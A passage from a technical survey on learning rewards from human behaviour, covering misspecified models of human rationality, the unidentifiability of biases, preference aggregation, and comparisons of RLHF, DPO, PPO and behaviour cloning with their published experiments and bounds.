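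This assumes that people know what is best but sometimes fail to choose it, and that the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. The single number κ represents everything that makes choices inconsistent, such as inattention, changing moods and considerations the designer left out. Zeng and colleagues mention another interpretation from economics, in which the randomness reflects a limited capacity to process information. The data don't determine κ separately from the size of the rewards. The driver who prefers the motorway to the back road by 1.25 with κ = 1 could equally prefer it by 0.63 with κ = 2.

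The model does not account for mistakes that people make consistently. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) lists several that psychologists have documented: people overvalue immediate rewards, overestimate their control over chance events and underestimate the inertia of moving objects. Random mistakes average out over a long record of behavior, but an algorithm that uses this model will interpret consistent ones as preferences.

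*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality overestimates the bottom reward. In tests on random MDPs and a simulated car, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the learner knew the person's bias, some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

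### Why the bias cannot be read off the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer a person's biases along with their reward from behaviour alone, though doing so would help. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

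Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and always returns π. Four kinds of pair show how different the explanations can be. Consider a driver who always takes the fastest route:

| Planner | Reward | Explanation of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Arriving early | Wants to be early and plans well |
| Perfectly wrong | Arriving late | Wants to be late and always picks the worst route for that |
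| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and drives this way regardless |
| Greedy, looks one step ahead | 1 for each action the driver in fact takes | Wants to make exactly these turns |

Observing the driver in more towns does not help when the model of the driver is wrong, although it resolves some of the ambiguity that remains when the model is correct. A driver who wants to be late but always chooses the worst route for that goal will take the fastest route in every town.

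The learner's regret can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. For example, if a learner chooses between two options, each worth between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A learner that commits to either option can incur all of that regret, and one that tosses a coin can still have an average regret of 1.

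Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not identify the right pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one instruction, to run the planner on the reward, turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But the indifferent and greedy pairs can be built from π with only a few instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The perfectly wrong pair is about as complex as the skilled one, since it only reverses two signs.

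Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than π, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and with the order of the questions. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture.

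The result about reversed signs does not need the conjecture, but pairs that are "about as complex" as each other can still have very different probabilities. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits makes the shorter one about a thousand times as probable. Such a small difference is a bad reason to prefer one pair, however, because it depends on the programming language, and another language could reverse it.

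### Breaking the tie

People routinely infer what others want and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a learner needs some of these "normative assumptions" as well.

Fairly weak assumptions about people help a lot. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the driver who is perfectly wrong. It does not rule out the greedy pair, because that driver is fully rational. A learner could rule out that pair by also assuming that people value outcomes rather than particular turns of the wheel, much as AIRL restricts its reward to states.

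A learner that has seen people pursue goals it already knows can learn how they plan and apply this to people whose goals are unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both this and the assumption that people are close to Boltzmann-rational. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. A learner could also ask people what they want. A statement such as "I hate being late" is still behaviour, so the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say, but few would object to that assumption.

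These replies seem right to me to the extent that nobody needs a unique answer from behaviour alone, but they leave open how accurate the assumptions have to be.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where a learner assumes one model of behaviour and the person follows another. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under its own model. They count the result as a success if this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

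| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely and no action is impossible | A wrong κ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

In the second row, the learner can be wrong about how often people make each mistake, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. The planner who sees only four steps ahead fails this condition, as does anyone whose usual choice is a mistake. For the whole ranking, κ must also be the same in every state, which excludes a driver who pays more attention on some roads than on others.

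Two standard models of the human can conflict. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a maximum causal entropy agent may take a worse action more often than a better one. In the earlier road network, one road led directly from A to B and another led to a junction with two roads to B. If the direct road is worth 0.5 more than each of the other two paths, its weight is e⁰·⁵ = 1.65 against 2 for the junction, so the agent heads for the junction 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the junction is the better choice.

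No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the learned reward may differ substantially from the true one even when these errors are small, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the difference by the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed unless actions have no influence on the next state.

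The reason is potential shaping. Suppose a person can go from a start to a finish directly or through a middle state. A learner that assumes γ = 0.89 cannot detect a bonus of 0.89x for entering the middle state combined with a penalty of x for leaving it, because the discounted penalty cancels the bonus. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.9, the discounted penalty is 0.9x, which makes the detour worse by 0.01x. With x = 1,000, that is a loss of 10, which outweighs the other rewards if they are around 1.

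A mistake about the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose a person walks on ice, where a step left or right lands straight ahead or on one of the two forward diagonals, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 1 for every rightward move then has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If both rewards flip sign for leftward moves, they produce identical behaviour on ice. On firm ground, where steps always go straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

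Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which any finite sample will contain. For any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the inferred ranking. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a Boltzmann-rational person with κ = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time. If B is worth 0.01 more, they pick A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Excluding tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of shaping that has no effect on choices.

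These are worst cases, and some matter less than they appear to. Someone who values A and B almost equally loses little if the learner reverses them, but the STARC distance ignores scale and counts the reversal as a complete failure. The example with the discount factor needs shaping rewards a thousand times larger than the other rewards, and a learner that penalises large rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the negative results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

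### When better models give better rewards

Hong and colleagues prove one negative and one positive result. The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the human, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one. Even so, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

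The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, the person is vastly more likely to choose actions very close to the recorded one, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The interval around that action can be so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes. The recorded action is then overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but a learner with the ordinary model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

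Their positive result requires both the true and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ, which means that the log probability of each action curves downwards by at least some constant c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to switch to vanilla. The inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)]

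where θ\* is the true value and the KL divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. With c = 1 and an average divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Improving the model of the person reduces this limit.

For particular biases the guarantee can be weak. If the learner's discount factor γ̃ differs from the person's γ\*, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

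where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 9, far too high to be useful.

The experiments were more favourable than this. In three small grids, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated a 30% chance of slipping, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. In both environments, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a model to imitate their combined behaviour. As they gradually shifted the learner's model of the human from near-optimal play towards this imitation,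 the error in the inferred reward fell.

In each of these tests, the learner had to infer a single number. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real problems. They add that squared distance between parameters poorly measures how differently two rewards rank policies, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

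The two sets of results are compatible. A learner that infers only the position of a landing pad cannot produce huge spurious shaping rewards, but a neural network that scores every transition can. Tolerance for a wrong model of the person therefore seems to depend a good deal on how much the designer already knows about the reward.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of people. RLHF normally assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, but W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge it by regret. To test the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid, in which players earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. People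 then compared pairs of clips, each three moves long. After removing those who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's total reward and regret. The average loss in predicting people's answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since the regret model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 57% and the total reward model about 54%.

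If people judge by regret and a program fits a "reward" to their answers in the usual way, the fitted numbers are advantages. Contrastive preference learning deliberately uses this, but a developer who mistakes the advantages for rewards can get bad behavior when the environment changes, as in AIRL's blocked maze.

Treating a learned advantage function as a reward can cause problems even in the original environment. Every optimal action has an advantage of exactly zero, so small errors in the fitted values determine what the agent does. If those values average +0.01 along some loop, the agent collects more reward by going round it forever than by finishing the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) examines this mistake.

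Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the quantities behind a chosen preference model, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three brought people's answers closer to the model. Showing the quantities requires already knowing the reward, so training and rewording are more useful in practice.

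### When people disagree

RLHF usually pools the judgements of many people and fits one reward to them. Zeng and colleagues state the assumptions behind such a reward: any two options can be compared, and preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group can violate transitivity even when each member satisfies it. Suppose three people rank three answers:

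- The first prefers y₁ to y₂ to y₃.
- The second prefers y₂ to y₃ to y₁.
- The third prefers y₃ to y₁ to y₂.

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability of 2/3 only when the rewards differ by log 2 ≈ 0.69. The reward would have to fall by 0.69 from y₁ to y₂, again from y₂ to y₃, and again from y₃ back to y₁, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

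RLHF then leaves the reference policy unchanged. For example, it keeps a policy that gives y₁ 80% of the time and y₂ and y₃ 10% each, although people would prefer y₃ to that policy's answers about 62% of the time.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single reward with a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, without a KL penalty, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against y₁, it wins half the time when it also gives y₁, a third when it gives y₂ and two thirds when it gives y₃, which averages to a half. The same average holds against the other two answers.

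On a summarisation task, a policy trained this way had a win rate of 0.598 against one trained by standard RLHF, with a language model as the judge. It is unclear how much of this moderate advantage came from handling cycles, since a model that compares two answers directly may also predict ordinary preferences better.

Pooling can also hide disagreement when preferences form no cycle. If 55% of people slightly prefer one answer and the other 45% find it offensive, the Bradley-Terry model scores that answer only 0.20 higher than the alternative. Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2023, fits a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the model's inputs, such as who is judging, affects the score. A developer can then choose answers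 by the low end of the range, which favours those that few people strongly dislike.

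## Whether to learn a separate reward model from preferences

RLHF and DPO normally fit the same Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, so both have the same error when raters disagree or judge by regret. They differ in how they get from the comparisons to a policy, and DPO takes much less compute. As Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, DPO needs neither a reward model nor the extra network that PPO trains to estimate values, and it avoids the usually slow step of generating new answers during training.

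RLHF takes more work than methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, but RLHF and related methods have performed better in most published comparisons. This is surprising because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the preference data used to train it. The answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning add no information either, because they are scored by the reward model rather than by people.

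### An answer that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, explain part of the difference with a small example. A model can give three answers. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The data consist of one comparison, in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, DPO's loss is

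log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. It does not depend on y₃, so a policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time minimises it just as well as one that always gives y₁. RLHF's optimal policy gives only answers that the reference sometimes gives, so it always gives y₁.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones RLHF cannot reach. DPO can therefore produce any policy that RLHF could reach by exploiting a reward model's errors, even though DPO has no separate reward model. This fits the finding that DPO-trained models also suffer from over-optimisation.

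The example depends on the reference giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, but a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. If the reference instead produced y₃ 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, the reward model could still score y₃ highly, because no comparison involves it. With β = 0.1, a score 0.6 above that of y₁ would lead RLHF to the same bad policy, with y₃ at 90%. In practice, the outcome depends on what values each method happens to give to answers outside the data, and on whether anything corrects them. RLHF has an advantage here because the policy generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them directly.

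Xu and colleagues illustrate this with small networks that choose among eight answers to each of eight prompts. Both DPO and the reward model overvalued some answers that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept the probabilities of these answers low.

They also trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model had been trained on a different data set, so its answers did not resemble those in the comparisons. An automatic evaluator rated 55.4% of DPO's answers safe, compared with 99.5% of PPO's. DPO reached 71.8% when the researchers first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF. Iterative DPO, in which the current policy writes new answers and a learned reward model labels them, reached 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful than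 PPO's. Narrowing the gap between the data and the model's own answers made DPO safer, but iterative DPO needs the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy's log probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P features, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With n comparisons and exact optimisation, the shortfall is of the order of

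√(d_R/n) for RLHF

d_P/(βn) for DPO

Staying close to the reference policy also adds to the shortfall of both methods, by an amount that grows with β. Setting β close to zero avoids this in RLHF, but in DPO it would make the method's own error very large. The best compromise for DPO is a β proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives a shortfall of order √(d_P/n).

Which method does better then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more features. If the reward has 100 and the policy 10,000, a million comparisons give a shortfall of about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO would need a hundred times as many comparisons to match RLHF. Nika and colleagues expect such differences mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

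They also conclude that RLHF has the smaller shortfall when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they say is usual for language models. Their bounds give this conclusion little support. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, but √(d/n) exceeds 1 whenever n is smaller than d. Up to constants, the bounds then allow every possible shortfall.

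DPO can outperform RLHF if no weighted sum of the chosen features equals the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO's error can still shrink towards zero if the permitted policies include the best one for the regularised objective. A separate reward model is therefore useful when rewards are simpler than policies, but harmful when the model is too simple to express what people want.

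### When the two methods should agree

Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so neither is simpler in the sense of having fewer features. Swamy and colleagues prove that in this case, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy.

To follow the argument, leave out the reference model and set β to 1. DPO then looks for the policy π that maximises

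Σ log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) )

Fitting a reward model means maximising the same expression with r(x, y) in place of log π(y|x). If reward models can represent exactly the same functions as the log probabilities of policies, both maximisations have the same solution, so r̂ = log π̂. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then produces the policy proportional to exp r̂, which is π̂.

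Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time. DPO's policy gives A 75% of the time. A reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.10, so reinforcement learning gives A three times as often as B, which is also 75% of the time.

The result also holds for training with a reference model if the permitted policies include the optimal ones. It does not depend on the number of comparisons or which answers they cover. When several rewards fit the comparisons equally well, as with the answer that nobody compared, RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions but may reach different ones.

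### Online against offline training

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the methods agree in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. They used DPO's loss throughout so that the choice of optimiser would not affect the result. They trained offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. The summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps.

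Contrary to the theorem, online DPO did better, with a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The lead stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training without any new human judgements also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO.

This experiment isolates the effect of the reward model better than a comparison with PPO would. However, the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training, while PPO keeps generating new answers as the policy changes, so the size of the gap may be different with PPO.

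One popular explanation is that DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy outside its data, as in Xu and colleagues' example. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but cite studies in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap. SimPO, a variant of DPO, also performs well without a reference model.

When the researchers added enough new posts to nearly triple the training data, the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that extra samples make it easier to find a good policy even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier to solve even when the original squares already determine the solution. If that were the reason, more generated summaries should have helped further.

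Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries from the fine-tuned model alone, which GPT-4o labelled. Online training still improved the offline DPO model, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation. But online training that started from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, because the training amounted to relabelling the same model's summaries. The result suggests to me that much of the original gap came from training on the model's own answers. They reject that explanation, mainly because, in theory, such answers contain no new information.

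The last of the existing explanations is that reward models generalise better, and the experiments support it. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than a policy's log probabilities did, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why the same network, starting from the same weights and learning from the same data, should do better when it outputs a single score.

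### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues propose that the best reward is often a simpler function than the best policy, even when the same network can represent both. A reward model can judge a route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Computer scientists describe many problems as easier to check than to solve.

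Neural networks tend to fit data with simple functions, so a reward model can learn a simple reward from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

DPO does not get the same advantage from its implicit reward. For single tokens, this reward behaves more like a soft Q-function than a reward. A Q-function already contains the results of planning, so learning one is about as hard as learning the policy.

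If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o provided the training pairs and judged the results. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

In the other, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To score a summary accurately, a reward model would need the human-written one, and a policy that had it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

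They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

These results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict some of them too. Any method has little room to improve a two-word summary. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been poor, since a post contains little information about the exact words someone chose to summarise it, and online training with a poor reward model would fail under most of the explanations. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. They did not test the hypothesis's further prediction that online training should have a larger advantage on longer tasks that need more planning, such as those of software agents.

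### PPO and DPO in the 2024 trials

The main direct comparisons of PPO and DPO date from 2024 and used models that are now well behind current ones. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had also used. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model won 42% of comparisons, the DPO model won 30%, and 28% were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

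PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO lowered the success rate of Code Llama 34B from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Early trials that found DPO superior may therefore have tested PPO at well below its best.

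Ivison and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, once with DPO and once with PPO on each of five sets of comparisons. For each set, PPO's reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering skills from coding to truthfulness.

| Comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
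| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more than the method. Across 14 data sets, DPO-trained models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

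A better reward model helped only slightly. With UltraFeedback, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

A separate reward model can also score answers to prompts that have no comparison data. When Ivison and colleagues trained the policy on prompts from the maths benchmark's training set, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to as high as 62%. DPO cannot use such prompts unless a person or a model labels the answers.

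This flexibility can also hurt performance. In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, PPO with the large reward model scored 65.8 and DPO 64.1, although a sentence in the paper gives the opposite ranking. When the researchers added extra maths and coding prompts to PPO's training, its score fell to 58.9, lower than the model scored before any preference training.

### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, developers do not need to infer a reward because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code on test cases. In their programming experiments, Xu and colleagues gave code a reward of 10 if it passed every test and zero otherwise. Training a policy on such a reward is ordinary reinforcement learning, since the reward is not inferred from people's choices.

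These experiments also compare PPO with DPO when neither depends on a learned reward model. On the introductory problems, PPO solved 44.4%, while iterative DPO, which used the test results to label the model's own programs, solved 34.2%. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, PPO solved 22.4%. DPO, which learned from correct and incorrect programs in the data set, solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. PPO's advantage cannot come from inferring a better reward, but it may come from testing new programs throughout training, which keeps giving the policy feedback on its current mistakes.

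Checkable rewards have become central to training models that reason at length. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were both trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes using fixed rules to compute rewards for maths, code and logic. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the policy might exploit the models' errors, but still used them to judge whether answers to general questions were helpful and harmless.

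Published training recipes now often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models in 2025 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning mainly on checkable rewards. For Llama 4, released the same year, Meta used reinforcement learning followed by a light round of DPO. Zeng and colleagues (2026) still present the three-stage RLHF procedure as the standard way to learn from human preferences. Whichever method they use, developers still need preference comparisons for questions that no test case can settle, such as whether an email to a professor is polite enough.

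## Whether to learn a reward from demonstrations or copy them

Sometimes developers have demonstrations but no comparisons. For a language model, demonstrations are prompts paired with good answers. Developers usually use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning. The alternative is to infer a reward from the answers and train the model to maximise it, which usually requires generating text during training and often requires running a second network.

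The classic reason to learn a reward rather than copy demonstrations is compounding error, which can make the performance gap between a cloned policy and the demonstrator grow with the square of the task's length. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard first stage of training language models, even though this argument would suggest that it works badly for tasks as long as a thousand-token answer.

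### Why cloning need not get worse with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went back over the classic argument. Suppose a learner has n demonstrations of T steps each, the total reward lies between 0 and R, and the learner picks from a set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. The older analysis counts the share of steps at which the clone picks the wrong action, which falls in proportion to log|Π|/n. It then allows for a loss of up to R for a mistake at any of the T steps, so the clone's shortfall is of order

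RT log|Π| / n

If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows with T².

Foster and colleagues instead analyse cloning with the log loss, which maximises the log probability of the recorded actions, as SFT does. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that the shortfall is at most of order

R log|Π| / n

This bound no longer depends on the length of the task. With 1,000 demonstrations, log|Π| = 10 and a total reward of at most 1, it is 0.01, ignoring constants. The older bound is 5 for a task of 500 steps, which is more than the maximum total reward.

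The proof treats a whole trajectory as a failure if the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in it. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the failure rate is the same whether we follow the clone or the expert. The clone may then make many more mistakes in unfamiliar states, but a failed trajectory cannot lose more than R.

The classic bound is correct, but it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. If a clone's mistakes are scattered over many trajectories, the demonstrations will reveal them unless they are very rare. Common mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few trajectories, each of which can lose at most R in total.

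The result holds only if |Π| stays the same as tasks get longer. This is plausible when one network chooses the action at every step, as in a language model. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns if there is a reward at every step. DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner reaches, still helps in that case. Foster and colleagues prove that when the steps share one policy, even an algorithm that can query the expert this way cannot do better in general.

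People also answer the same prompt in different ways, so the expert behind a set of written answers is random. The main part of the bound is then of order

√(σ² log|Π| / n)

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the return. Halving the shortfall now takes four times as many demonstrations. Since σ² is never more than R², length still does not matter if the reward is, say, one point for a correct answer. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², and again asking the expert does not help in the worst case.

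In practice, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If even the best policy it can represent errs with probability ε at each step, the shortfall can be as large as RTε. This may well happen when a small model imitates a much larger one, or a person.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each clone the same architecture as its expert, so that this assumption held. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, lengthening the episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not make the clones noticeably worse. But when a small GPT-2 model learned from another to close brackets in the right order, its performance fell as the strings got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated policy, and the expert's weights did grow with length. This result agrees with the theory but makes it less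 reassuring, because longer proofs and programs are usually harder to write too.

### What is different about text

Because a language model's dynamics are known and deterministic, a learner needs only computing power to practise, not a robot or a simulator. This removes GAIL's main practical drawback, its need for millions of steps in an environment.

It also removes much of GAIL's advantage. On simulated robots, adversarial methods seemed to beat cloning because they matched the states the expert visited as well as the expert's actions. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the KL divergence from expert to learner into these two parts, one for states and one for actions. In text, however, a state is just the tokens chosen so far, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The divergence between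 the two distributions of states at step t is therefore the sum of the divergences at all earlier tokens. Adding the two parts gives

Σₜ γᵗ KLₜ

where KLₜ is the divergence between the expert's and the learner's predictions of token t, averaged over the expert's text. With γ = 1, minimising this is SFT. Matching states thus adds nothing under this divergence except a different weight on early and late tokens. An IRL method for text has to gain its advantage in some other way, such as a different divergence, a limit on the reward or better generalisation from few examples.

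A model also has little chance to recover from mistakes in text, because it cannot delete a token it has written. A driver who drifts towards the verge, by contrast, can steer back to where the expert would be. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is why practising on its own answers improved their model's performance so little. Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon's SequenceMatch gives the model a token that erases the previous one. Even without that token, a model can correct a mistake in the next sentence.

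### Learning a reward from written answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, state the IRL problem for language models on two levels. The upper level looks for the reward r that maximises

E[log π_r(y|x)]

over the demonstrations. The lower level defines π_r as the policy that is best for that reward under the RLHF objective. The gradient of the upper level with respect to the reward's parameters is

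(1/β) ( E[∇r(x, y)] − E[∇r(x, ỹ)] )

where y is a demonstration and ỹ is an answer that π_r writes. This is the gradient of maximum entropy IRL again.

If the reward can be any function, the best π_r is the same policy that SFT aims for, so the two-level problem gains nothing by itself. Li and colleagues' own example shows where a difference can come from. There are three possible answers, the reference model gives each a third of the time, and the data contain one demonstration, of the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. IRL with rewards limited to between 0 and R gives it a probability of

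exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β))

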